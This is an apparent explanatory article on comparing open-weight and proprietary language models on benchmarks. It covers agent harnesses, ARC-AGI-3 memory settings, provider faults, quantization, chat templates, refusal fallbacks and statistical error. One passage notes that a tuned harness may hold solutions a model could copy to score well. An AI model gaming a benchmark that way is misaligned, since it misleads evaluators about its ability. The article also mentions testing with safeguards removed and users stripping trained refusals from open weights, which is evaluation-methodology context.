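The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek averaged eight attempts at each DeepSWE task and three at each Terminal-Bench task, so luck on individual attempts is unlikely to explain the whole range.

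DeepSeek concludes that its model transfers well between harnesses, which is fair in the sense that its score doesn't collapse in any of them. But changing the harness moved the score by more than four points here, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* notes that papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in a model.

The two configurations with only a command line did best on both tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, likewise finds that a harness's complexity doesn't predict how well it works, and that a minimal harness with well-chosen tools can nearly match a full-featured one. So an evaluator with little time to build a harness needn't assume that a simple one will handicap a model.

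The choice of agent harness matters more than which version of it is used. When DeepSeek tested four versions of Claude Code, scores varied by 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench.

The harness also affected how much extra thinking helped. On DeepSWE, raising the effort level made the least difference in Claude Code, where the model used comparatively few extra tokens. In Minimal, the model started with the lowest score, gained the most and used the most extra tokens. An effort level chosen from a pilot in one harness may therefore be wrong for another.

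Developers often use more than one harness in a single column of results. DeepSeek ran DeepSWE in mini-SWE to match that test's official setup, most of the other programming tests in Minimal, and the visual tasks in Claude Code. The column heading, "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, max", identifies the weights and the effort level but not the harness.

### Harness effects on other models

Changing the harness has had larger effects on other models. Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential part of a test's setup, and found that changing it shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of that test.

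The harness may matter less as models improve, because a strong model can work around a clumsy tool. Epoch AI says that weaker models depend on the harness more, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports figures consistent with this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a minimal harness and 77.6% in a fuller one.

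Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this expectation and found that it did not hold. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require web research or reading files. Starace predicted in advance that the harness would move a model's score by at least 10 points and that stronger models would be less sensitive to it. The results supported the first prediction, with a swing of up to 28 points for Claude Opus on the second of GAIA's difficulty levels. They contradicted the second, because the strongest Anthropic model gained the most at that level from harnesses that imposed more structure on its work.

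The two sets of results can both be right. A model that already solves more than three-quarters of a familiar test has little left to gain from a better harness, but harder questions leave more room for improvement. The harness may therefore still affect a leading model's score on a difficult new test.

Starace also found that splitting the work among several agents helped the Anthropic models on the harder questions but not those from other developers. Such a harness would favor Anthropic's models even if the evaluator used it for every model.

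*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives another example, from simulated customer service for a shop. Changing the agent type, a single setting in the test software, moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tripled with an agent type that includes worked examples. But the study used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and no single model's change was statistically significant. All three models did worst with the same agent type, which is more convincing evidence that the setting matters.

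Identical total scores can also hide differences between harnesses. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 of 39 tasks) in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model therefore solved six tasks only in the first harness and six only in the second, and it solved 38 of the 39 in at least one.

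Part of that disagreement is probably chance, because a second run in the same harness would also turn some successes into failures. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared the two kinds of variation across benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. A company with a particular job in mind should therefore test its own tasks in the harness it will use, even if published averages barely differ.

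### ARC-AGI-3 and the lost reasoning

The clearest case of a harness undoing the effect of thinking comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize tested every model in a standard harness that was meant to be minimal and neutral. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's staff examined its attempts and found two problems:

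- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
- When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, including early discoveries about the rules.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the record, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The improved run used the maximum thinking level, but the improvement came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning.

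OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's score came from the standard harness and apparently from different games, because ARC Prize's official leaderboard uses a semi-private set. On that leaderboard, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%.

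It is less clear whether that lead was fair to OpenAI. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the two models differed in what they could remember, even though they ran in the same harness.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different developers would create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

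ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, this means keeping hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction. In September, ARC Prize published results for both harnesses on the semi-private games:

| Effort level | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
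| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with thinking off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum thinking effort in the standard harness. Raising thinking effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve.

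In the standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with no thinking at all. This may be because a model with thinking off puts more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A larger budget doesn't explain the adapter's advantage, because runs with the adapter cost less at every effort level. On games that the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

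OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compared that with the model's 62.7% score without that harness. The headline is half right. The harness accounts for the 37-point difference, but the newer model also contributed a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features.

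GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same gap in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100% with a provider adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness.

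| Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 70.3% | 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, by 8.7 points |
| Adapter against standard harness | 100% | 79% | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 21 points |

Only the first row compares the models under one rule. It shows which model plays better when it must rely on notes it chose to write down. It doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at the games when both models have a good memory, and the second row doesn't establish that it is worse. Settling that would take a run of Claude Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's own memory features.

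Such a run might well end in a tie. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for the older Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% in the standard one. The company is advertising its product, and its harness may do more than preserve memory. But if Claude Fable 5.2 gained a similar amount, both models would score close to 100% and would differ measurably only in cost and number of actions.

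### One harness for all, or one for each

ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because the standard harness compares models through the same interface, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer made for it. The standard harness corresponds to the same-settings rule and the adapter to the best-effort rule.

Using the same harness for every model lets other people repeat the test, makes new models easy to add, and prevents anyone from improving a favored model's score by giving its harness more attention. CAISI runs its agent tests this way. Almost all of them use a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

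But a common harness isn't necessarily neutral, because developers train models inside particular harnesses. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in several versions of Claude Code as well as in OpenCode, Pi and its own harness. *AgencyBench* (2026) looked for the effects of such training by running models in its own harness and in the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. In Anthropic's kit, the open-weight models GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 scored 10.6% and 8.6% higher, and the paper suggests that their developers may have trained them for it. In OpenAI's kit, GPT-5.2 scored 1.3% higher, while the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 12.8% lower.

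The comparison covered only 10 scenarios, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that a proprietary developer's harness doesn't always put open-weight models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's kit would have made two of these three models look better, and OpenAI's would have made the third look worse.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's results either. DeepSeek trained the model in OpenCode and Pi, among other harnesses, yet it scored about as low in them as in Codex, which DeepSeek doesn't list as a training harness. The model did best on DeepSWE in mini-SWE, which isn't listed either. Training in Minimal mode, which is similar to mini-SWE, may have helped there, or a command line may suit programming tasks. An evaluator can't rely on a model's training history alone to predict which harness favors it.

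Tuning a harness for each model avoids forcing one model to use another's tools and comes closer to showing what each can do. But a tuned harness may start to contain solutions, which a model could copy to score well. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that one official agent for a customer-service benchmark loaded examples that overlapped with the benchmark's test questions.

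Chollet's distinction between general settings and benchmark-specific help is a good way to decide which settings a fair comparison should allow. Keeping a model's reasoning between turns is useful in almost any long task, so a higher score with that setting is some evidence of how the model performs elsewhere. A list of common puzzle-game rules would raise the model's score only on ARC-AGI-3.

Under the default rule, each model runs in the product its customers use, such as Claude Code for Claude. Open-weight models often have no single product like this, so the evaluator has to choose one, for instance the harness the developer recommends, and name it.

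### Tuning both models equally

An evaluator can tune harnesses the way Aali and colleagues tuned prompts, putting equal effort into each model and using development tasks that won't count towards the score.

Choosing a harness and measuring its final score require separate tasks, because the best of several results is partly lucky. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on every task with any of eight harnesses, and an evaluator tries each harness on a different set of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. The highest of eight independent scores will on average be about 1.4 standard errors above the true value, so the "best" harness will appear to reach about 79% but will average 70% on new tasks.

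If the evaluator tried eight harnesses for one model and only one for the other, then reported the scores from that search, the first model would gain about nine points from luck alone. Trying eight harnesses for both models would roughly even out the luck, but both scores would still be too high. Scoring the chosen harnesses on new tasks removes this exaggeration.

The evaluator can start with a short list of harnesses, including a minimal one and those each developer recommends, and give each model the same number of trial runs and hours of engineering. Each model is also worth trying in the harness that its rival's developer recommends, because GLM-4.6 did better in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one. After using the development tasks to choose a harness for each model, the evaluator freezes both harnesses and runs the test. Any later fix, such as a corrected tool definition,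 should be available to both models.

The split can follow ARC Prize's, which lets anyone develop a harness on the public games and uses the semi-private ones for the official score. When outsiders submit a harness, ARC Prize also checks whether its public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other on ARC-AGI-3, or 3 points on the older ARC-AGI-2. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest that the harness had been fitted to them.

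*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. If one model wins in all of them, the result probably reflects the weights. If the winner changes, the evaluator can say which model suits which harness but shouldn't attribute the advantage to the model alone. With two models and three harnesses, this takes six sets of runs instead of two. If that is too many, the evaluator could run the additional combinations on a random sample of the tasks.

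### Memory and processor limits

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs a computer, and it can fail if that computer is too small. Anthropic discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to how the two systems enforced the same limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed the agent's container (the isolated environment the agent works in) as soon as the container exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

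Anthropic then ran the test under six sets of limits, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of the six show the pattern:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

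Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed had been heading for a wrong solution anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, success rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed. For example, agents could install large software packages or run test programs that need a lot of memory.

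The memory limit can favor one model over another. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model to data, some AI models begin by installing a standard collection of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and succeed under the same limit. Both approaches work when the limit is generous.

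The size of the effect depends on the test. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect was in the same direction for the several Claude models Anthropic tried. The company says the pattern seems to hold for other developers' models, though it hasn't tested them rigorously.

Anthropic advises setting a guaranteed amount of memory and processing power for each task, and a higher limit at which the system stops the agent. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two amounts differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leads of less than three points until the two setups are documented and matched.

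Success rates can also vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. Anthropic noticed this variation but did not measure it formally. An evaluator who runs the proprietary model at midday and the open-weight one overnight can therefore add a difference that the harness and effort level don't explain. Alternating the two models' runs on the same machines over several days spreads that difference across both.

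## Running open-weight and proprietary models without handicapping either

A busy server is only one way the company running a model can change its score. A proprietary model usually comes from its developer's own service, but an open-weight model can come from many providers or from the evaluator's own machines. Epoch AI considers faults at providers the biggest source of errors in evaluations. Most of these faults lower the score when the model is open-weight, while for proprietary models the harder problem is often finding out which system produced the answers.

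### Faults at the provider

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond through various providers. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, though some models varied much more than others. Epoch AI found these faults:

| Fault | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The provider rejects requests because too many arrive at once | The question counts as wrong |
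| The answer arrives empty or cut off, even though it is under the token limit | There is nothing to mark |
| The provider caps output below the limit it advertises | Long reasoning stops early |
| The provider's cap is too low for the test, as with gpt-oss-120b at several companies | Epoch AI had to leave the provider out |
| The answer takes more than ten minutes | The request times out |
| The model repeats part of its answer until it hits the limit | There is no final answer |
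| The effort setting never arrives, as with gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock | Low, medium and high effort perform the same |

To measure providers, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the request still failed. It normally clears such errors before publishing a model's score. If a provider rejects 10% of requests, a model that would get 80% of the questions right scores 72%, and an equally good proprietary model appears to lead by eight points. An evaluator comparing models should therefore rerun failed requests, but a company choosing a provider for a live product should count them, because its customers will run into the same failures.

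Providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common in the weeks after a release, when evaluators most want results, so early comparisons are the most likely to underrate an open-weight model.

The developer's own service can act as a reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data-security guarantees than other providers, which matters to evaluators whose test questions are private. Proprietary models can raise the same problem. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.

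### Compressed number formats

A provider can save memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. The common FP16 format uses 16 bits per parameter, FP8 uses 8 and MXFP4 uses about 4. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the model's score for each possible next token, so the model sometimes picks a different token.

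These small errors are more likely to matter during long reasoning. Suppose rounding has a 1-in-100,000 chance at each token of sending the model irrecoverably off course. The risk is 0.5% over a 500-token answer but 39% over 50,000 tokens of thinking. This invented example exaggerates the risk, because real models can correct some of their errors. Still, turning thinking on for both models could widen a gap caused by one model's server.

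Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a set of tests for companies that serve its Kimi models. The set includes the AIME 2025 math contest because its long solutions expose damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. The long solutions also expose faults in the cache, where the server keeps its calculations for earlier tokens.

It's usually best to test a model in the format its developer serves, which isn't always the most precise one. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model learned to work with the rounding. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a provider has compressed a model further. Epoch AI says the methods for detecting this require a correct local copy for comparison, knowledge of the provider's software and control over the random seed, which some providers don't allow.

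### Chat templates and hidden helpers

A language model continues a single piece of text, so software first has to combine a conversation into one text. A chat template does this by adding special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model learned a particular set of markers in training and can behave strangely if one is missing.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The first run on vLLM produced 218.

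The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so Kimi K2 often continued the user's text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray code, and it discarded tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. After Moonshot AI corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model name only the available tools. The service also tidies the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, but neither feature comes with the weights.

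An evaluator who runs downloaded weights against a proprietary service may therefore be comparing a bare model with one that has helpers. To compare products, the evaluator should give the open-weight model similar helpers. An evaluator who wants to compare weights can at least check how many of the open-weight model's failures are formatting errors that a helper would have caught.

### Giving a model its earlier thinking back

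Some models need their previous thinking returned to them on every turn, but a common way of connecting to models loses it. MiniMax (2025) compared the scores of its open-weight model, MiniMax-M2, when the harness kept the model's previous thinking and when the harness discarded it.

| Test | Thinking kept | Thinking discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (simulated customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
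| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI cites the 23-point difference as an effect of the programming interface. MiniMax traces it more specifically to lost reasoning. Thinking was on for both scores, but OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which most providers support, had no standard way to send reasoning back to the model, so many harnesses dropped it.

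MiniMax uses these figures to recommend its own service, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But the effect is plausible, because GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning. The small difference on SWE-bench Verified shows that an evaluator can't judge the size of the loss from one test.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with its thinking history preserved. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, users should return the model's complete message each time, including its reasoning. In the card's example, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the first three, and the user then asks for the other two. The model can name them only if the harness has returned its reasoning. Otherwise it makes up new ones, as Together AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* warns. An evaluator can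 run this exchange in a minute to check a harness before starting an expensive test.

The right setting can change between versions of a model, so a harness that worked well for an older version can handicap a newer one. Moonshot AI's *Model differences* explains that Kimi K2.5 doesn't support returned thinking, K2.6 supports it but has it off by default, and K2.7-code always uses it.

### How CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2

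CAISI avoided the differences between providers by running GLM-5.2 itself:

1. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service or any other provider's.
2. It chose the FP8 version over the 16-bit one, because Z.ai itself appeared to serve FP8 to its users.
3. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for context length, output limit, sampling and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). It also preserved the model's reasoning and set thinking to maximum.
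4. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, to rule out configuration errors and check that FP8 didn't noticeably harm the model.

The fourth step is the most useful for other evaluators to copy. A server with a low output cap, a broken template or a lost effort setting would probably have scored well below Z.ai's results. AIME also requires long reasoning, so heavy damage from compression would have had a good chance of showing up in the scores.

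Smaller losses are easier to miss. AIME has only 30 problems, so if a model gets 95% of them right on average, the standard error of a single run can be as much as 4 points. A setup that lowers the model's score by three points could easily go unnoticed. Moonshot AI's *Benchmark best practice* recommends 32 runs of AIME and 8 of GPQA Diamond. With 32 runs, the standard error on AIME falls to 0.7 points or less.

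Neither test involves tools or several turns, so matching both scores wouldn't reveal most faults that affect agents. MiniMax-M2 could match its published GPQA Diamond score in a harness that discards its thinking and still lose 23 points on Tau². An evaluator who plans to test agents should also reproduce an agent score or compare tool calls directly. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, for example, replays Moonshot AI's prompts through another provider and compares the tool calls with those from the official service. Moonshot AI's fuller set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

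Matching the developer's score also doesn't show that the developer found the best settings. If the scores differ, a good way to look for the cause is to send the same questions to the developer's service. If the service reproduces the published score and the evaluator's copy doesn't, the fault is probably in the copy.

Evaluators can't host an open-weight model themselves until its weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a few days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. The model's hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a selection of tests. Its overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the rating had a wider margin of error than those of other models.

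### One proprietary name, several systems

An evaluator can't inspect a proprietary model's weights, number format or template, and usually sees only a summary of its thinking. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that Claude Fable 5 may decline requests to reproduce its internal reasoning. A prompt that asks both models to write out their internal reasoning could therefore cause refusals from Fable 5 but not from the open-weight model.

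The developer's app may also add instructions that the programming interface doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely dealt with these problems. Someone who tested the same model through the programming interface, without that prompt, might have got the worse responses.

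The service can also change while the model's name stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard limited the model's help with developing rival AI models, and users got no notice when it did. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within two days, Anthropic revised its documentation to describe a visible safeguard instead.

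Anthropic later withdrew the model and re-released it with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on the programming test APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Another update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, made the model's biology filter block far fewer harmless requests.

Reusing the June score in a later comparison with an open-weight model would have put Fable 5 about 10 points above what its customers were getting. Downloaded weights stay the same, so the evaluator can rerun the open-weight model at any time. A proprietary model can change, so it helps to test both models within the same few days, record the dates and exact version names, and rerun a sample of the proprietary model's tasks at the end. If the sample's score differs from the first run by more than chance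 would explain, the service may have changed during the test.

### Refusals and answers from another model

Claude Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answers requests the classifiers block. Through the API, a blocked request returns a refusal unless the evaluator has turned on this substitution, called fallback. Anthropic's built-in fallback doesn't work on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so the same test script can get answers through Anthropic's API and refusals through those platforms.

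Refusals are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, explains that a refused task typically scores zero by default and looks the same as a failed one. Inspect can instead report each refusal as an error and record which model gave each answer.

The choice between the two treatments can matter enormously. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both of Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond:

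| How Vals AI treated refusals | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answered instead | 93.18% | 2nd |
| Refusals counted as wrong | 55.56% | 94th |

The difference consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, which make up about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, where fewer tasks set off the classifiers, the two treatments gave 75.14% and 74.92%.

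Moonshot AI's table for Kimi K3 has a column for "Claude Fable 5 (max, w/ fallback)", in which Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions in place of Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, the table lists 93.5% for Kimi K3, 92.6% for Fable 5 with fallback and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 and Fable 5 both had thinking at its maximum, but if Opus 4.8 answered as many of the questions as it did for Vals AI, the table can't establish how Kimi K3 compares with Fable 5 alone.

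Fallback can also happen partway through an agent's task. On the programming test SWE-Marathon, Kimi K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, with fallbacks on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot AI acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's score. But Opus 4.8 scored 40 on its own, so the substitute's lower ability doesn't easily explain the result. The switch itself may hurt performance. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model that takes over a partly written answer receives the visible text but not the thinking behind it. Later turns in the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute, so a single blocked request can affect much of a task.

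One way to separate the models is to compare them only on tasks that never triggered a fallback, as Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those tasks, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. Every model has to be scored on the same tasks, because the blocked ones may be harder or easier than the rest. Even then, the result doesn't cover the subjects that the classifiers block most often.

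Where refusals count as wrong, an evaluator can also calculate how much they could have lowered a model's score. If a model scores S and refuses a share r of the tasks, it would have scored between S and S + r had it attempted them all. On Moonshot AI's own programming test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 and refused 10 of 80 tasks, or 12.5%. If Moonshot AI counted those as failures, which it doesn't specify, the model could have scored as high as 77.3 without refusals. Kimi K3 scored 72.9, so the refusals make it unclear which model is better at the work.

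### Testing with safeguards switched off

CAISI removed most of this uncertainty by running its capability tests on special versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had no system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests. These versions kept their model-level safeguards, which are the tendencies to refuse that developers train into the weights. GLM-5.2 also kept its trained refusals and had no added classifiers, so the conditions were similar for all the models.

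This is a good way to compare what the models can do, but the proprietary scores don't describe the public products. The public uses Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with safeguards on, while anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. On subjects that the safeguards block, a proprietary model's lead over GLM-5.2 can therefore be smaller for the public than in CAISI's results. In the extreme case of Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over. The safeguards probably make almost no difference on school mathematics, where there is little reason to block anything.

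CAISI's method may also understate what people can do with open weights, because users can remove trained refusals and CAISI didn't test a model altered in this way. This probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's results in agentic cyber work, since the model refused none of the ten tasks on which CAISI counted refusals.

Most evaluators can't get a proprietary model without its safeguards. They can still choose a treatment of refusals that fits their question:

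| What the evaluator wants to know | Safeguards on the proprietary model | How to score a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights can do | Off if the developer allows it | If they must stay on, report the range from S to S + r |
| What a customer receives | On, with the product's usual fallback | Score the final answer and report how often another model gave it |
| What the named model does by itself in public use | On, without fallback | Count it as wrong |

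## Working out whether a gap survives a change of settings

Even when both models run properly and the evaluator treats their refusals the same way, one will usually score higher by chance. A gap in scores is good evidence about the models only if it is larger than chance would produce and still appears under other reasonable settings.

### The size of chance differences

A benchmark is a sample of tasks. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond stand in for all the graduate-level science questions its makers could have written, and a different 198 would give the same model a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

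standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or about 2 points. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

The gap between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 95.5% for GPT-5.5 and 91.4% for GLM-5.2, with standard errors of 1.5 and 2.0 points. GPT-5.5's lead of 4.1 points has a standard error of 2.5, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GLM-5.2 by 11.8 points, again with a standard error of 2.5, so chance isn't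 a plausible explanation for that gap.

Small tests such as the AIME, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, are much noisier. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues showed in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that results on such tests could depend on the random seed, sampling settings, prompt format and even hardware. When they retested models under standard conditions, reinforcement learning produced modest gains, far smaller than earlier papers had claimed.

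Evaluators now often run each task several times, which removes only part of the noise. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the GPQA Diamond questions right and has an even chance on each of the rest, so that it averages 90%. The standard error is 2.1 points with one run and 1.6 with four. More runs could not bring it below 1.4, because they don't reduce the noise from which questions happen to be in the test. Treating four runs of 198 questions as 792 separate questions would give 1.1 points, which is too low.

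A published margin may leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard for 66 difficult command-line tasks, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.9% with a margin of 3.2 points, which reflects variation between runs. By the formula above, a single run of 66 tasks at that score would have a standard error of about 6 points. A reader who wants to know how Opus 5 does on similar tasks beyond these 66 should allow for a margin of more than 3.2 points.

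Models also differ in how much their scores vary, so an evaluator can't apply one model's margin to another. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* reproduces a leaderboard in which GPT-5.5 has 67% with a margin of 6 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 has 59% with a margin of 2.

### Pairing the answers

When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. The evaluator can remove much of this shared luck by comparing the models question by question. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap.

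Suppose model C gets 180 of the 198 questions right and model D gets 170. C leads by 10 questions, or 5.1 points. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the two models' mistakes overlap:

| | Mistakes overlap heavily | Mistakes are nearly unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Only C is right | 14 questions | 26 questions |
| Only D is right | 4 questions | 16 questions |
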